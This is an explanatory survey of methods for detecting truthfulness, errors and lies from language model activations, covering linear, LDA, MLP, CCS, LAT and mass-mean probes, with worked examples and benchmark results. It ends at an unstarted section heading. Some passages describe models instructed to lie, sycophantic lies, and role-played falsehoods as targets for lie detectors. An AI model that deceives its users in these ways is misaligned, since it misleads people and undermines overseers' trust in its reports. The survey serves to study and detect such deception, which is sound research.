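# Linear probes and more complex methods for detecting truthfulness in language model activations

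## How truthfulness is read from a model's activations

A large language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so the wording often doesn't reveal which it is. Researchers therefore record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true from false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the total as a score for falsehood. More elaborate detectors replace the sum with a neural network, track activations through many layers of the model, compare several answers to one question, or alter the model's computation so that false answers stand out more. Whether a linear probe detects falsehood as well as these methods depends largely on how researchers fit it and what they count as a falsehood.

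### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers, and a basic probe uses only one of those hidden states.

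In models of this type, a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so only the states at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. Azaria and Mitchell gave a reason to expect these states to contain some information about whether the sentence is true. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people once believed this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is likely to be followed by something about the other planets. To predict both continuations well, a model needs some internal record of which sentence was false.

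### False statements, errors and lies

A probe applied to the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can have three different targets, depending on how the sentence was produced. If a researcher pastes it into the model's input, the target is a false statement that the model has not asserted. If the model answers a question with it because Sydney is its best guess, the target is the model's own error, and the hidden state may contain little to mark that error beyond signs of uncertainty. If the hidden states single out Canberra but the model outputs Sydney, perhaps because its instructions demand a misleading answer, the target is a lie.

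Authors often conflate the three. Marks and Tegmark are unusually careful in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They study only the factual truth of plain declarative sentences, and explicitly exclude correct question answering, insincere opinions, and compliance with a request for a wrong answer. Benchmarks of model honesty tend to be less careful. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier ones for often confusing a lack of knowledge with deception.

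Even when the agreed target is lying, the training labels can be wrong. A common method is to instruct the model to be either honest or deceptive and train the probe to distinguish the two instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the instruction label matches whether the model actually lied. With equal numbers of both instructions, the agreement is ½[(1 − *d*<sub>honest</sub>) + *d*<sub>deceptive</sub>], where each *d* is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the labels agree on only 75% of the trials. In a control experiment in the same paper, probes still distinguished the instructions when the inserted responses stated nothing true or false, so a probe trained this way can score well without detecting lies.

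A probe's training data largely determines what it detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception, all of them linear, that differ mainly in their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred to the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

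### The basic probes

Let $x$ be a hidden state, and let $y$ be 1 for a false item and 0 for a true one. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average hidden states of the false and true training items, and let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability of falsehood:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training searches for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

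$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -y_i \log p(x_i) - (1-y_i)\log\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

The sum on the right measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. The term on the left is the L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights, and $C$ sets how much the sum counts relative to the penalty. In scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python implementation, $C$ is 1.0 by default, a smaller value makes the penalty relatively stronger, and an infinite value removes it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, set $C$ to 0.001 for their main probe, so the sum is multiplied by a thousandth of the default value. Because the loss is summed over examples, the same $C$ makes the penalty relatively stronger on a smaller training set. At 0.001, the average loss is multiplied by 5 for 5,000 examples and by 0.5 for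 500.

This setting matters because hidden states have so many entries. If a training set has no more examples than the hidden state has entries, some weighted sum will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. The penalty makes training less likely to produce such accidental fits.

The difference-in-means probe computes its weights directly, without a search. Its score is $\delta \cdot x$, where $\delta$ is the average false state minus the average true one. Marks and Tegmark call it a mass-mean probe.

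Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, starts from the same gap and corrects it:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry of the hidden state varies around its class average and how the entries vary together. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. In practice, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate from limited data because it has about 8.4 million distinct values for a hidden state of 4,096 entries. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with one that treats all entries as independent and equally variable. With complete shrinkage, LDA gives the difference-in-means direction.

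All of these probes draw a flat boundary between true and false. An MLP probe, a small neural network, can draw a bent one. With a single hidden layer it computes

$$p(x) = \sigma\bigl(v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + a) + b\bigr)$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of $W$ is a weighted sum of its own, and the zeroing lets each of them matter in one region of the space and vanish in another. Without it the whole formula would collapse into one more weighted sum.

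### AUROC

Using a probe to flag hallucinations requires choosing a threshold score. Most comparisons leave the threshold unset and report AUROC, the chance that a random hallucinated item (one that is false or unsupported by its source) scores higher than a random truthful one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two truthful ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four hallucinated-truthful pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses AUROC because it needs no threshold and does not change with the share of hallucinations, which varied widely across its datasets.

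A probe with a respectable AUROC can still have poor accuracy if its cut-off is badly chosen. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. Using activations from the 28th layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the standard cut-off of 0.5, because it classified roughly 70% of the sentences as true when about half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

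### Two linear probes, two very different scores

The choice among linear probes can matter as much as the choice between linear and non-linear ones. In a simple example, hidden states have only two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Within each class, both entries are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. False items average one unit higher than true items on $x_1$ and the same on $x_2$, so the difference in means is $\delta = (1, 0)$.

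If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the gap between the class averages divided by that standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The difference-in-means probe scores each item by $x_1$ alone. The gap and the standard deviation are both 1, so $d = 1$ and AUROC is $\Phi(0.71)$, about 0.76.

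LDA multiplies by the inverse covariance first:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its score is $x_1 - 0.9\,x_2$. The gap between the classes is still 1, because $x_2$ has the same average in both. The variance drops to $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$, so the standard deviation is 0.44. This raises $d$ to 2.29 and AUROC to $\Phi(1.62)$, about 0.95.

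On its own, $x_2$ has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance. But it contains only the noise that also affects $x_1$, so subtracting it makes the signal in $x_1$ clearer. A researcher who used difference-in-means as the linear baseline and then reached 0.95 with a neural network could easily attribute the gain to the network's nonlinear boundary, even though a better weighted sum achieves the same gain.

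The covariance correction can make a probe worse on a new dataset where the activations are correlated differently. Suppose a new dataset has the same $\delta$ but the two activation entries are uncorrelated. The LDA weights from the old dataset now give an AUROC of about 0.70, and if the correlation flips to −0.9 they give about 0.65. Difference-in-means stays at 0.76 in both cases. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only to held-out items from the training dataset. Which linear probe is better can depend on whether a study tests transfer, meaning performance on a dataset other than the training one.

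### When the two averages coincide

If two classes of equal size have the same average hidden state, the best logistic regression has zero weights and does no better than chance. This fact helps in judging several later experiments.

To see why, start with all weights and the constant at zero, so that every item gets a probability of ½. A single example changes the loss with respect to the weights at the rate $(p(x_i) - y_i)\,x_i$. That is $+\tfrac12 x_i$ for a true item and $-\tfrac12 x_i$ for a false one. Averaged over a balanced dataset, the slope is

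$$\tfrac14\mu_0 - \tfrac14\mu_1 = -\tfrac14\delta$$

The slope with respect to the constant is zero by the same count. If $\delta = 0$, no small change of the weights improves the fit, and because the logistic loss is convex, no large change does either. The L2 penalty is also lowest at zero weights, so it doesn't change this result. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove a more general version for every convex loss. They also prove the converse, that if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any such loss, the class averages must be equal.

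A very small $C$ imposes a strong penalty that keeps the weights close to zero, where the slope formula gives $\delta$ as the downhill direction. Logistic regression with a very small $C$ is therefore nearly a difference-in-means probe. As $C$ grows, the weights can use correlations as LDA does. Raising $C$ helps until the harm from fitting accidental correlations outweighs the gain from using real ones, and the value at which this happens depends on the data.

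Hidden states can hold information about truthfulness even when the true and false items have equal averages. Suppose the true items sit at 0 along some axis and the false ones are split equally between −1 and +1. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression performs at chance, but a small MLP can separate the classes without error. If an experimenter removes the mean difference, a theorem therefore guarantees that a linear probe will fall to chance, but a non-linear probe may still separate the classes. The linear probe's fall to chance also doesn't show that the mean difference was the whole signal. In the two-entry example, deleting the $\delta$ direction leaves only $x_2$ and an AUROC of 0.5, even though $\delta$ alone had reached only 0.76 when 0.95 was possible.

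### Choosing the token and the layer

Marks and Tegmark used an experiment to choose which hidden states to study. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the claim was TRUE or FALSE. They then reran the prompt many times, each time swapping in one hidden state from a run in which the prompt said Toronto instead of Chicago. If the swap pushed the model's answer towards TRUE, they treated that hidden state as important. One cluster of important states was over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and they took their activations from the full stop, at layer 15. The last word was less suitable because the activations there sometimes grouped by the word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

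Other studies choose by convention which tokens' activations to use. Lee and colleagues use the last token of the input, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu average over all the tokens of the response. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares probes trained on the last token, on the average across tokens, and on every token separately, and tests them all on averaged activations.

Choosing a layer is harder, because the best one varies with the model and the sentences being classified. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate probe on each of five layers. For OPT-6.7b, the 20th layer was best, with 71% accuracy against 64% for the last layer. For LLaMA-2-7b, the 16th was best, with 83% against 71%, a 12-point difference due to the choice of layer alone. On sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, the 28th layer was best, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change.

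Choosing the best layer by its score on the test data makes the reported score too high. Suppose all 32 layers of a model had a true AUROC of 0.80. On a test set of 250 false and 250 true items, each measurement would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the highest of 32 independent measurements would be near 0.84. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. Lee and colleagues put it at 0.010 or less for their own layer selection, which is still more than the gap between some competing methods. The 71% and 83% that Azaria and Mitchell quote in their summary are best-layer figures of this kind, although they also give the results for the other four layers.

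Researchers can choose which layer to probe without using test results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their layers at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the model's depth before they had any results. *LUMOS* (2026) picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. Lee and colleagues rank layers by cross-validation within the training data, and also report an "oracle" probe that uses the best layer in hindsight. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) takes a middle course. It picks the best of six layers on the original statements and keeps that layer for reworded versions, which inflates the scores on the originals more than those on the rewordings. The worst case in a comparison of methods is when one detector uses its best layer and its rival uses the last layer.

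### Supplied answers and free generation

In the supplied-answer setting, also called paired-example or teacher-forced, researchers write true and false items beforehand and feed them to the model. For example, Azaria and Mitchell used a table of the elements to build the pair "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", taking the false number from another row. This setting gives researchers control because the labels are certain, the classes are balanced, and each false item is paired with a true one on the same subject. But the way the false items were written may have left traces in their wording, and the model might never have produced either item in a pair.

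In the free-generation setting, the model writes its own answer, which is then labelled. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of this type, illustrates its labelling with the question "Who is the richest person who didn't finish high school?" The references list Amancio Ortega as a correct answer and Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg as incorrect ones, so a response naming Bill Gates counts as a hallucination. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each response with the references and labels it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The benchmark excludes abstentions from the test.

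This is closer to how people use chatbots, but a judge can mislabel an answer, and question difficulty can also affect the score. A model makes more mistakes on obscure questions, and its hidden state reflects the question as well as the answer, so a probe may partly learn which questions are hard. A supplied pair rules out that shortcut because both answers follow the same question. If one detector has an AUROC of 0.95 in one setting and another has 0.75 in the other, that is therefore weak evidence about which detector is better.

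### SAPLMA and the meaning of complexity

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), a detector that much of the later work uses as a baseline. The original was an MLP with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, applied to the hidden state at the final word. Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the probe for five passes over the data and tested it on a topic left out of training. To check whether the network was just memorising, they also trained it on shuffled labels. Its accuracy on its own training data was then 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

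Later authors use the name SAPLMA for several different classifiers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as a logistic probe on the last layer, and Marks and Tegmark also list the 2023 work under logistic regression. Lee and colleagues call it logistic regression in their literature review but an MLP in their results. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* keeps the original three hidden layers, while Li and colleagues use two, with 256 and 128 units. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an MLP on activations averaged over all tokens and expands the acronym differently. A SAPLMA result in a comparison may therefore come from either a linear probe or a neural network, and readers need the methods section to determine which.

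"Complex" can also mean several things. A complex method may have more parameters. On a hidden state of 4,096 entries, the original SAPLMA has about 1.09 million parameters, while logistic regression has 4,097. A method may also use more of the model's layers. DRIFT, a detector by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, takes differences between four layers of Llama-3.3-70B and ends up with 49,164 inputs, which it classifies with ordinary logistic regression. Other methods have more complex training. HaloScope, as Li and colleagues implement it, compresses the hidden states, uses their size in the compressed space to assign provisional labels, and then fits a logistic regression to those labels. Representation-engineering readers, which derive a concept's direction from contrasting prompts, and learned steering vectors, which change the hidden states before classification, add other kinds of stages.

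Some methods need extra samples from the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu train one probe to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. The sampling happens only in training, so the trained probe needs a single forward pass, or one run of the text through the model. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer for contradictions with ten others. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version requires no trained probe, but it needs ten further passes through the model for every answer it checks.

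## Logistic regression against representation engineering on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on thousands of statements with known labels. People can't label statements when they don't know whether they are true, so other researchers looked for ways to find a direction of truth with few labels or none. Four alternatives to logistic regression appeared between 2022 and 2024: Contrast-Consistent Search, Linear Artificial Tomography, mass-mean probing and a two-dimensional "truth subspace". Where researchers compared them on statements similar to the training data, logistic regression did as well or better. Some alternatives did better on unfamiliar kinds of statement, but the choice of training data usually mattered more than the choice of method.

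### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced labels with the logical rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts by writing out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recording a hidden state for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and does the same for the "No" states. Without this step, the easiest thing for a probe to detect would be which word the text ends with.

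Call the two centred states $x^+$ and $x^-$. A linear probe turns them into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that each version is true. (Here a high score means true, whereas the formulas in the previous section used it for false.) Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition without learning anything, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

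To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and chooses "Yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. That happens exactly when $p^+ > p^-$, and since both come from the same weights $w$ and the same constant, the constant drops out:

$$w \cdot (x^+ - x^-) > 0$$

A trained CCS probe is a weighted sum applied to the difference between two hidden states. The loss does not fix its sign, because a probe that is right on every question and one that is wrong on every question can both reach zero loss. Burns and colleagues scored both signs on the test set and reported the better result, which uses one bit of information from the labels.

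"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, logical inference, story endings, common sense and question answering. The averages exclude T0, which was trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The gap between CCS and logistic regression was wider on GPT-J, where they scored 61.7% and 78.1%. GPT-J is the only one of the six that works by predicting the next token, as modern chatbots do.

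These results roughly separate the effect of labels from the effect of the algorithm. Logistic regression received the same pairs of hidden states as CCS, so most of its 12.5-point lead must come from the labels, although some may come from its ability to weight the two states separately. Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method without labels, which finds the first principal component of the differences $x^+ - x^-$, the direction along which they vary most. It scored 70.1%, so CCS's loss function added about one point.

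### What an untrained probe scores

A linear probe with random weights is a fairer baseline for CCS than random guessing, which gives 50% on a balanced yes-no test. Under the scoring rule for CCS, these untrained probes average about 75% on some of the easier datasets, so an accuracy of 71% can be less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. Reversing a probe's weights turns every right answer into a wrong one and vice versa, so random probes would average 50% if each had to keep its original sign. The extra 25 points arise because the better sign is chosen afterwards and truth accounts for much of the difference between the two hidden states. Training still improves on random probes, and going from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors.

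CCS also doesn't find a unique direction. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the direction found by CCS and retraining lowers accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Repeating this gives at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions with similar accuracy. Removing the difference in means instead lowers the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression to about 50%, as the theorem on equal averages implies. The difference in means, which is computed from labels, therefore captures linear information about truth that any single CCS direction misses.

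A deeper problem is that the loss doesn't measure whether answers are true. Suppose half of the questions are about animals, and a probe can easily read this from the hidden states. The probe could give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every animal question and the reverse for all the others, and its loss would be zero. A few labelled examples would reveal this mistake. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that zero loss is possible for arbitrary features of this kind. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of prominence. Centring removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

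### Linear Artificial Tomography

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which uses prompts about a concept to elicit the model's representation of it. For truthfulness, LAT inserts a question and an answer into a template that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" and records the hidden state at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, it uses contrasting prompts that tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person.

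LAT then forms pairs, subtracts one hidden state from the other, scales each difference to a standard size, and takes the first principal component of the results. This component is the "reading vector", and LAT scores a new answer by taking the dot product of its hidden state with that vector. For truthfulness, the pairs can be random. If half the answers are true and half are false, about half of the pairs match a true answer with a false one, so truth contributes to the variation among the differences. The method works when truth contributes more than anything else does. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that in a small fraction of runs the first component captures a superficial feature of the examples instead.

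On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LAT averaged 60.7% accuracy across three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat with its best set of training examples. Picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 32.3%, and asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 47.2%. LAT also beat CCS by 82% to 69% on six datasets with DeBERTa, a model built to analyse text rather than generate it.

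LAT's 13-point lead over CCS is weak evidence that its algorithm is better. Zou and colleagues copied the CCS figures from Burns and colleagues, but ran LAT with their own templates and took the hidden state at the word naming the concept. Burns and colleagues had found that a principal component and CCS were about equally accurate on identical prompts, so the templates and the choice of token probably explain much of the difference.

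These tables don't include logistic regression, so they don't show whether LAT can match a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues reported 86.1% for logistic regression on DeBERTa, but that average includes four sentiment and topic datasets that Zou and colleagues left out. LAT also needs labels to choose the layer and the sign of the vector. With one set of examples, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 54.2% at the layer chosen on validation data and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test.

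### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark trained their mass-mean probe on the same labels as logistic regression, so their comparison isolates the effect of the algorithm better than the tests of CCS and LAT do. They trained both probes and CCS on simple statements about cities or numbers, then tested them on other topics and sentence forms. The three methods transferred about equally well in the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, but mass-mean probing did worse than the other two in the 7B version.

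All three probes did well on one demanding transfer test. After training on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" statements, each exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish-English translations in the two larger models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the test with a classifier that uses only short sequences of words. That classifier scores 49%, while the published probes reach 97%, so wording can't explain their accuracy.

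To test whether the probes were detecting plausible text rather than true text, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish passages with a likely last token from passages with an unlikely one. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be more probable, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. Probes trained on plausibility therefore can't replace probes trained on truth.

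Mass-mean probing had a clear advantage only when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to change the model's output. They added each direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them as true, with 1 meaning that it treated them like true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, directions trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for mass-mean probing and 0.33 for logistic regression. However, a mass-mean direction trained on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, though it classified truth poorly, so a direction's effect on the output is an unreliable guide to how well it detects falsehoods.

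### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann raised the best-known objection to the early probes in 2023. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which had been trained only on affirmative statements, on statements containing the word "not", and it failed. A truth detector should also work on negated statements, so they concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

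Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe might learn how closely names are associated instead of whether a statement is true. In affirmative statements about cities, the true ones link closely associated names, such as Beijing and China. Negation reverses this relation, so "The city of Paris is not in France" links two closely associated names but is false. A probe that had learned association would systematically misclassify negated statements and so do worse on them than guessing.

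Hidden states in some layers fit this account. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, perpendicular further on, and the same later still. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows how this affects detection. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, ranking almost every true-false pair the wrong way round, while probes from the middle layers transferred well. High accuracy on the kind of statement a probe was trained on therefore doesn't show that its layer is suitable for other kinds.

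Larger models reduce the problem but don't always remove it. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" ones, accuracy was 7% for the 13B model and 55%, only slightly better than chance, for the 70B model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the classifier that sees only wording scores 0% on this test, as expected, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the label of every sentence and leaves the number words unchanged. The 13B probe got almost as many labels backwards as this classifier, which has no access to the model.

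Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, answered the objection by attributing the failure to the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes were logistic regression, mass-mean probing, an MLP and a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in that model's instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the four probes performed almost identically.

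The near-identical scores are good evidence that the early failures didn't come from using too simple a probe, since the MLP gained nothing from its curved boundary. The count of topics is less impressive, because Bao and colleagues treated any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so a probe that ranked only 51% of pairs correctly would count as transferring to negation. They did rule out that the probes create the truth direction themselves. On statements about animals, the four probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 when Llama-3.1-8B had randomly initialised weights, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

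### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate a hidden state as

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average state for the topic. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

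The formula shows why training on affirmative statements alone is risky. In such statements the true and false averages differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so that sum is the direction the difference in means gives. In negated statements they differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. When the affirmative probe scores negated statements, the gap between true and false is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

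If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe gets negated statements backwards. If they are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements. This matches the sequence Marks and Tegmark saw across layers, where the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned.

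It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, each half true and half false. $t_P$ then cancels from the averages for true and false statements, and the difference in means is $2t_G$. Bürger and colleagues estimate $t_G$ by least squares, which gives the same direction on balanced data. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including negated statements in the training set, and an ordinary mass-mean probe can benefit from it too.

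The full detector from Bürger and colleagues, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), also learns a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, using logistic regression. It multiplies the truth score by the square root of the number of tokens, then trains a small logistic regression on this scaled score and the polarity score. It needs labels for both truth and polarity. Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with logistic regression and CCS on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, training all three on affirmative and negated statements.

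| Test (accuracy, %) | Logistic regression | TTPD | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics not in training | 94.5 | 93.9 | 82.3 |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 70.2 | 75.1 | 69.7 |
| Truthful and lying replies in role-play | 79 | 95 | 73 |

Once the training data included negations, logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics, but TTPD did better on new kinds of text. The largest gap, 16 points, comes from a small test of 49 lies and 55 truthful replies, where logistic regression's accuracy varied by about 8 points depending on which statements it was trained on.

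That gap could come from a better direction, a better cut-off, or both. Bürger and colleagues added the polarity score and the length correction because different statements need different cut-offs. Comparing the methods by AUROC would help to separate the two explanations. Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their experiments partly because its scores on several test sets were distributed much like those of the mass-mean probe, as expected from the algebra.

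### More varied data or a new algorithm?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and kept eight of them, from three kinds of task, for testing. They trained logistic regression and mass-mean probes on LLaMA2-7b-chat, using narrower or wider selections of data.

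| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression (%) | Mass-mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA only | Eight other datasets | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets, none from the test tasks | The same eight | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| All 49 datasets | The same eight | 79.1 | 71.6 |

Training on 41 datasets instead of one raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by about 15 points for logistic regression and 20 for mass-mean probing. Switching between the two methods changed it by about one point. Part of the improvement may come from a better choice of input, because Liu and colleagues also used the training tasks to select which attention heads (the components of a layer that move information between tokens) to read. But the variety of tasks mattered much more than the number of examples, since accuracy generally rose as they added more kinds of task, and ten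 examples from each dataset worked almost as well as 800.

The choice of algorithm still had some effect, but which one did better depended on the test. Logistic regression beat mass-mean probing by more than seven points when its training data included examples from the test datasets. On unfamiliar tasks, mass-mean probing was slightly better in LLaMA2-7b-chat and about five points better in Mistral-7b (77.1% against 72.2%). Liu and colleagues think this is because mass-mean probing does not search for a direction during training, so it is less able to fit accidental patterns.

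The variety of the training data also determined how much a far more complex detector improved on the linear probes. Liu and colleagues retrained the entire language model to judge answers, which changes billions of weights instead of a few thousand. Trained only on TruthfulQA, this detector fell from 79.5% on TruthfulQA to 56.5% elsewhere, almost as badly as the linear probes. Trained on 41 datasets, it reached 77.7% on unfamiliar tasks, seven points above the better probe.

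Smaller experiments also indicate that the content of the training set matters a great deal. Marks and Tegmark improved transfer by adding the opposites of statements already in the training set. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements improved transfer even to datasets that contained no comparisons. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on clean, simple factual statements about several topics generally ranked answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

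Variety can only help so much, because a model may not have one signal of truth for every task. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes to spot errors in a model's own answers and found that they transferred mainly between tasks requiring similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. They concluded that models have several truth signals, each tied to particular skills. Spotting a model's own errors is harder than the test Liu and colleagues set, which used wrong answers taken from multiple-choice options or convincing false ones written by GPT models. Even on that easier test, their probes were wrong about 30% of the time on new tasks.

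The signal can differ even between easy and obscure questions of the same type. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two signals, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that depends only on the generated answer. The first is more common for well-known people and places, which the model has stored knowledge about, and the second is more common for obscure ones. A probe trained on easy facts could therefore learn mostly the first signal, even if those facts cover many topics.

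Varied training data also has to separate truth from the features that correlate with it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which Bürger co-authored, uses 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes it compares failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Negated statements helped earlier probes by separating truth from association, but for these responses a training set would also need to separate what is true from what the character believes.

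## The Truthfulness Separator Vector: steering a model in order to detect hallucinations

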